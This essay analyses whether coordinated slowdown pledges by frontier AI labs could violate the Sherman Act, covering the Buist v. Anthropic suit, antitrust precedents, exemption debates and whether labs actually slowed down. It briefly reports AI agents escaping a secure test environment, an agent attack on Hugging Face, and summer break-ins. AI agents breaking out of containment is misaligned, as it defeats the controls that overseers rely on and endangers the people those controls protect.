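On 28 July, employees of the leading labs published a petition called "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace" AI that automates AI research. MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026) reported more than 1,200 signatures that day. SmarterX's *OpenAI, Meta, Google and More Just Asked Washington to Slow AI Down* lists Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, among the signatories.

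In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) then called for a slowdown himself. According to Ball, he had considered the 2023 letter premature because models at the time acted too incoherently to teach researchers much about the danger. He said he changed his mind because AI was now helping to build better AI across the industry, and because the Hugging Face attack showed what a more capable group of agents might do. He also wanted outside evaluators to work inside the labs, because a lab that writes its own safety reports chooses what to leave out.

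Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all responded favourably that day. Amodei had written that the government should mediate talks between labs, or at least grant "a narrow waiver" from antitrust law for certain safety conversations. Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or legislation before starting work. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) dates that reply to 14 September. The next day OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

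BP needed more than three years of price changes to show Perth's other petrol sellers what it wanted, while Amodei got three favourable answers in a day. The essay does not deserve all the credit for this, because the labs had just been through the same kind of accident, and a common shock can lead rivals to the same opinion without any of them following another. The weeks of private talks also make it harder to tell who influenced whom.

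### What the plaintiffs allege

The case, *Buist v. Anthropic PBC*, began on 18 September in the federal court for the Northern District of California. The four plaintiffs subscribe to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini, and want to represent all paying subscribers in the United States. They say the four companies broke section 1 of the Sherman Act, the 1890 law against agreements "in restraint of trade", by agreeing to improve competing products more slowly. They want an injunction and treble damages (three times the loss they can prove).

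Stan reports that the plaintiffs rely entirely on press reports and public statements by named executives, with no leaked emails or confidential witnesses. In the plaintiffs' words, the agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public", with Amodei's essay as the offer and the other leaders' replies as the acceptance. They also argue that Amodei requested a waiver because he knew the companies were coordinating, and that the companies' decision to go ahead without one shows intent.

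That last argument is weak. The request shows only that Amodei saw a legal risk, and companies often seek permission for things that turn out to be lawful.

The plaintiffs object to rivals replacing "individual accountability" with collective restraint. They don't claim that the companies' safety concerns are fake, and they don't object to a company slowing down on its own. They also accept that the companies may ask Congress for regulation or an exemption (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, Associated Press).

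### Why acting alike is not enough

Section 1 of the Sherman Act covers agreements, so rivals who merely behave alike don't break it. In *Theatre Enterprises v. Paramount* (1954), a suburban cinema near Baltimore sued film distributors that had all refused to give it new films until downtown cinemas had shown them. The distributors said each had its own commercial reasons, and a jury believed them. The Supreme Court let the verdict stand and held that conscious parallelism is not in itself a conspiracy.

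*Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) made such cases harder to start. Telephone customers alleged that regional phone companies had agreed to stay out of each other's territories. The Supreme Court ruled that plaintiffs must allege enough facts at the outset to suggest an actual agreement, and that parallel conduct plus a bare claim of conspiracy is insufficient. The customers had quoted one company's chief executive, who said publicly that entering a neighbour's territory might make quick money but would not be right. The majority did not infer an agreement from this statement, because each company had obvious reasons of its own to stay in its territory.

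The Buist plaintiffs have more evidence than that: a proposal, three favourable replies and a confirmation of private talks. But the replies were not necessarily promises. Altman welcomed a federal framework of safety requirements, and a company can support a law that would bind everyone without promising its rivals anything in the meantime. Lehane's confirmation shows that three of the companies had been talking, but not that they had agreed to slow down.

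When plaintiffs lack direct proof of an agreement, courts look for "plus factors", circumstances that make an agreement more likely than independent decisions. The table applies the usual factors to the public record.

| Plus factor | What the plaintiffs can point to | What the labs can answer |
|---|---|---|
| A shared motive | A slower race would save every lab money | Each lab also fears an accident, whatever its rivals do |
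| Conduct against a firm's own interest | The July petition acknowledged intense pressure not to slow down alone | After the summer's break-ins, caution may pay even for a lab acting alone |
| Contact between rivals | Several weeks of joint work | Rivals can lawfully discuss safety |
| Sudden, similar moves | Three replies within a day | The leaders matched each other's words, not their release schedules |

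The Ninth Circuit, whose rulings bind the California court, has made it difficult to infer an agreement from companies' similar conduct. In a 2015 case, guitar buyers accused manufacturers of agreeing on minimum advertised prices. The manufacturers had a common motive, belonged to the same trade association and had adopted similar policies. The judges rejected the claim anyway, partly because a powerful retailer had pressed each manufacturer to adopt such a policy. The labs could similarly argue that the summer's incidents gave each of them its own reason to act.

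Conduct against self-interest is the most awkward factor for the labs. In the first section's example, a lab that keeps a safety practice alone earns 2 instead of 6, so a judge who sees several labs accept that risk together may well suspect a deal. The theory of repeated games offers an innocent explanation, because a patient lab can profit from restraint if it expects rivals to respond in kind. Judge Richard Posner accepted this kind of reasoning in a 2015 case about text message prices. He ruled for the phone companies because the evidence fitted tacit collusion, which is legal, as well as it fitted an agreement.

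### When a public statement becomes an invitation

A company can make an offer to its rivals without meeting them. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), the manager of a Texas cinema chain sent eight film distributors the same letter, which named all eight as recipients. He asked them to impose minimum ticket prices on cinemas that showed their films later. They complied, and the Supreme Court inferred an agreement because each distributor knew that the others had received the same proposal and that the plan would work only if all of them took part.

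Public announcements can work the same way. In 1990 the Ninth Circuit revived a case against oil companies that had publicised changes in their wholesale prices. It held that a jury could reasonably conclude some of the announcements were meant for competitors. A rejected invitation to coordinate isn't an agreement, but it can still lead to enforcement action. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) settled with Valassis, a printer of newspaper coupons, after its chief executive used a call with investors to propose ending a price war. The FTC relied on its own statute, which covers unfair methods of competition even when no rival accepts the invitation.

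Other defendants have won on similar facts. In 2008 AirTran's chief executive told investors that the airline would rather follow a competitor than lead in charging for checked bags. Delta introduced a fee about two weeks later, and AirTran followed within days. An appeals court found in 2018 that the passengers who sued had not produced enough evidence of an agreement.

The audience for a statement matters in all these cases. Investors have a legitimate interest in an airline's plans, and voters and officials have at least as strong an interest in whether AI is becoming dangerous. The Supreme Court has also held since *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr* (1961) that rivals may jointly ask the government for a law that would restrict competition. That protection should cover the July petition and most of Amodei's essay.

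The protection is weaker for statements about what the companies will do without a law. Anthropic's offer in June to pause if others verifiably did the same was closer to a proposal to rivals than to a request to Congress. Anthropic also specified exactly what the others would have to do, which a lab needs to know before it risks going first. Altman's remark about not waiting for legislation is probably the plaintiffs' best single quotation because it also concerns acting without a law, though he may only have meant joint work on safety standards.

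### Automatic illegality and the rule of reason

If the plaintiffs prove an agreement, its legality depends on its type. Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the rule of reason, which weighs benefits to competition against harm to it. They condemn a few types, such as price-fixing, as illegal *per se*, without hearing any justification. Felstead notes that an agreement to limit output is normally illegal *per se*, and that a coordinated pause is, in form, an agreement to stop developing and releasing products.

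He relies on *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), a case about limits on televised college football. The case also partly helps the labs. The Supreme Court described the automatic rule but declined to apply it, because teams cannot play a season without agreeing on some things. It then struck the limits down under the rule of reason. Labs could argue that a common safety standard also needs some agreement, but they would find it much harder to argue that an AI model can't exist unless rivals also slow down.

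The Justice Department has treated slower innovation as the harm in an antitrust case before. In 1969 it accused American car makers of conspiring to delay equipment that would reduce exhaust pollution, and the companies settled. The car makers had been suppressing a safety improvement, whereas the labs say they want time to make safety improvements, but a court would have to take the labs' word for much of that.

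Even under the rule of reason, safety may not count as a defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument as an attack on the policy of the Sherman Act, which assumes that competition is good for the public. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient with frontier labs, because the risks are catastrophic and fall mostly on people who aren't their customers, but he doubts that a company's lawyers would want to spend years litigating the question.

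### Better coordination, better evidence

Felstead uses a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett to show how the legal risk rises with the strength of the arrangement. Under the scheme, a lab pauses work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities, and other labs pause work on similar models until someone has dealt with the problem.

| Version of the scheme | Who decides on a pause | Antitrust risk, according to Felstead |
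|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Each lab, under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Common auditor | An evaluator with a separate contract with each lab | Intermediate, because one lab's failed test still stops another's work |
| Formal pact | The labs, by commitments to each other | High, and possibly illegal *per se* |

A pause is more likely to hold if labs commit to it, notify each other, allow checks and punish defectors. Felstead points out that these same features would establish the existence and terms of an agreement. A trigger strategy, in which a lab announces that it will resume racing if a rival does, has a similar problem. The threat deters the rival only if the rival hears it, but a plaintiff could then use the announcement as evidence.

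The damages could be substantial. As a hypothetical example, if a slowdown reduced the value of 50 million subscriptions at $20 a month by 5 per cent, the loss would be $600 million a year, and treble damages would be $1.8 billion. Each defendant can be liable for the whole amount, not just its own share.

In the two-lab example, the prospect of a judgment has the same effect as the customer's penalty in the Pentagon dispute. If an agreed practice carries a 10 per cent chance in each period of a judgment that costs each lab 20, the expected cost is 2 a period. That raises the discount factor needed to sustain the practice from 0.6 to 0.8. At a 20 per cent chance the expected cost is 4, and the labs cannot sustain the practice however patient they are. A lab that restrains itself without an agreement faces no such penalty, so the law encourages labs to coordinate without one, which is the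 form of coordination that is hardest to verify.

### The argument over an exemption

Felstead wants Congress or the antitrust agencies to create a safe harbour, a defined set of activities that labs could carry out together without fear of a suit. He made the case in Lawfare in March, using the existing protection for companies that share information about cyberattacks as a model. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) covers joint testing, shared information and pooled resources. Felstead doesn't want a general exemption, and he thinks a safe harbour would need conditions to stop labs from using it as cover for ordinary collusion.

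Officials had signalled their doubts before the September essay. In April the acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, Omeed Assefi, warned AI companies about unlawful information-sharing and collaboration, as reported in Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026). On 23 February, the Justice Department and the FTC had opened an inquiry into collaboration between competitors. In its comment on the inquiry, the Mercatus Center, a research centre that favours free markets, argued that the agencies should ask whether a collaboration is likely to restrict output or suppress innovation. It thought many AI collaborations would pass this test. An agreement to slow down, however, looks likely to fail it.

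The labs then asked Congress and regulators for a broad antitrust exemption. The title of Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* gives the administration's view that the companies were trying to protect their position from newcomers. FTC Chair Andrew Ferguson questioned the sincerity of companies that wanted both more regulation and an antitrust exemption, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, said there was "no world" in which he would agree to an exemption.

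Critics outside government were just as suspicious. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for an exemption a ruse. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can start a race to the bottom, but notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei asked everyone to slow down. Amodei acknowledges that people have accused Anthropic of regulatory capture, or wanting rules that serve its own interests.

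The suspicion is reasonable, but it applies to some requests more than others. A joint slowdown could preserve the leader's advantage and save all the incumbents some money. Permission to share safety test results would benefit them much less. A waiver limited to such sharing would also be easier to police, since an official could read what the labs had sent each other.

In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) put the question to a group of antitrust experts. Most opposed a formal exemption but thought guidance from the agencies would help. One saw "little reason to clutter the law with bespoke exceptions" and suggested that a standard-setting body could be enough. Another warned that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. One contributor, however, wanted an exemption or guidance for any explicit coordination,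 to avoid a slippery slope. Another preferred guidance because the *Professional Engineers* decision may prevent courts from weighing safety against competition at all. The Chamber, a business lobby, chose the contributors, so their views may not be representative of the profession.

The Justice Department can issue a business review letter, which tells companies whether it intends to challenge a plan, but the letter doesn't bind private plaintiffs, so it would not have prevented *Buist*. Felstead adds that state attorneys general don't have to follow federal enforcement policy either.

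Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law allows more joint safety work than the debate about a waiver suggests. For example, under a federal law on research ventures, companies that register a joint project face only single damages and are judged under the rule of reason. This protection doesn't generally extend to limits on the members' other research, so it could cover a shared testing laboratory but probably not a pause. In April, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were already sharing information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, to stop Chinese companies from copying their models, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026).

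### Whether anyone slowed down

Release dates show little sign of a slowdown. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in late April and GPT-5.6 in late June. GPT-6 Astra was in use by September and GPT-6.2 Astra by mid-November, so OpenAI's releases stayed roughly two to three months apart. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June and Fable 5.2 on 9 November. That five-month gap is longer than the two months between Mythos Preview and Fable 5, but most of it came before Amodei's essay, and Anthropic also released Claude Opus 5.5 during it.

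The models kept improving quickly too. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many benchmarks into a single index, on which Fable 5.2 scored 174 and the previous leader, GPT-6 Astra, scored 169. The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year, so a five-point gain would have taken about four months at that rate, but this one took closer to two.

These figures are a poor test of what the labs decided in September. A model released in November may have finished most of its training before then, and a slowdown in research that began in the autumn might not affect releases until spring. Work inside the labs is more informative, and METR had unusual access to it at Anthropic. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November, estimates that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March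 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed most of the increase to AI's help with the research. Outsiders can't check the estimate, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, but it suggests that Anthropic was still speeding up weeks after its chief executive called for a slowdown.

Fortune reported on 26 September that OpenAI was pausing training for a second time, after its agents had again escaped from a secure test environment. In November, Anthropic delayed its next training run by at least six weeks. Each company acted alone, and OpenAI was responding to its own accident. Neither delay is good evidence that the September statements had created a practice that the labs expected each other to keep.

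An agreement can be illegal even if nobody carries it out, but private plaintiffs can collect damages only for a loss they have suffered. If the labs never slowed down, their subscribers lost nothing. The companies' best defence against damages may therefore be that their public commitment to restraint had no effect, though a lab that wants its rivals' trust would be reluctant to prove that in court.

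### From signals to explicit arrangements

On 29 September, eleven days after the suit, leading AI companies signed a set of voluntary commitments with President Trump, who had dismissed calls for regulation two weeks earlier. The administration named the commitments the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is its new term for all AI, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026). Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that, under deadlines the White House announced on 3 December, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX are to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, and minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

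The accord solves some of the problems of tacit coordination. The companies no longer have to guess which practice the others will adopt or when, and anyone can check whether a company has hired an auditor. The auditors could also reveal lapses sooner, depending on what they are allowed to see and publish. But the September calls were meant to slow development, and the announced measures put no limit on its speed.

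For the same reason, they carry little antitrust risk. Presidential approval would not necessarily protect a stronger pact. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), oil companies argued that officials had known about and encouraged their scheme to support petrol prices. The Supreme Court held that this gave them no immunity, because Congress had not authorised the scheme.

Amodei's November essay asks for legislation instead. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) goes through Amodei's five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators with employee-like access, a speed limit on AI that improves itself (the 60-to-90-day wait described earlier), and pacing of the frontier as a whole. Amodei would also let the government block risky training, but he opposes a general pause. *AI leaders beg* (Axios, 2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser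 to the president, called the plan "regulatory capture".

A law of this kind would remove most of the antitrust problem, since companies that obey a legal requirement are not conspiring. It would also bind a lab that preferred to race, which signalling between the other labs cannot do. In June, Felstead considered legislation the cleanest solution but the least likely in the near term. Until Congress passes such a law, a lab can lawfully slow down by itself and say why, but it takes a legal risk if it asks its rivals to promise the same.
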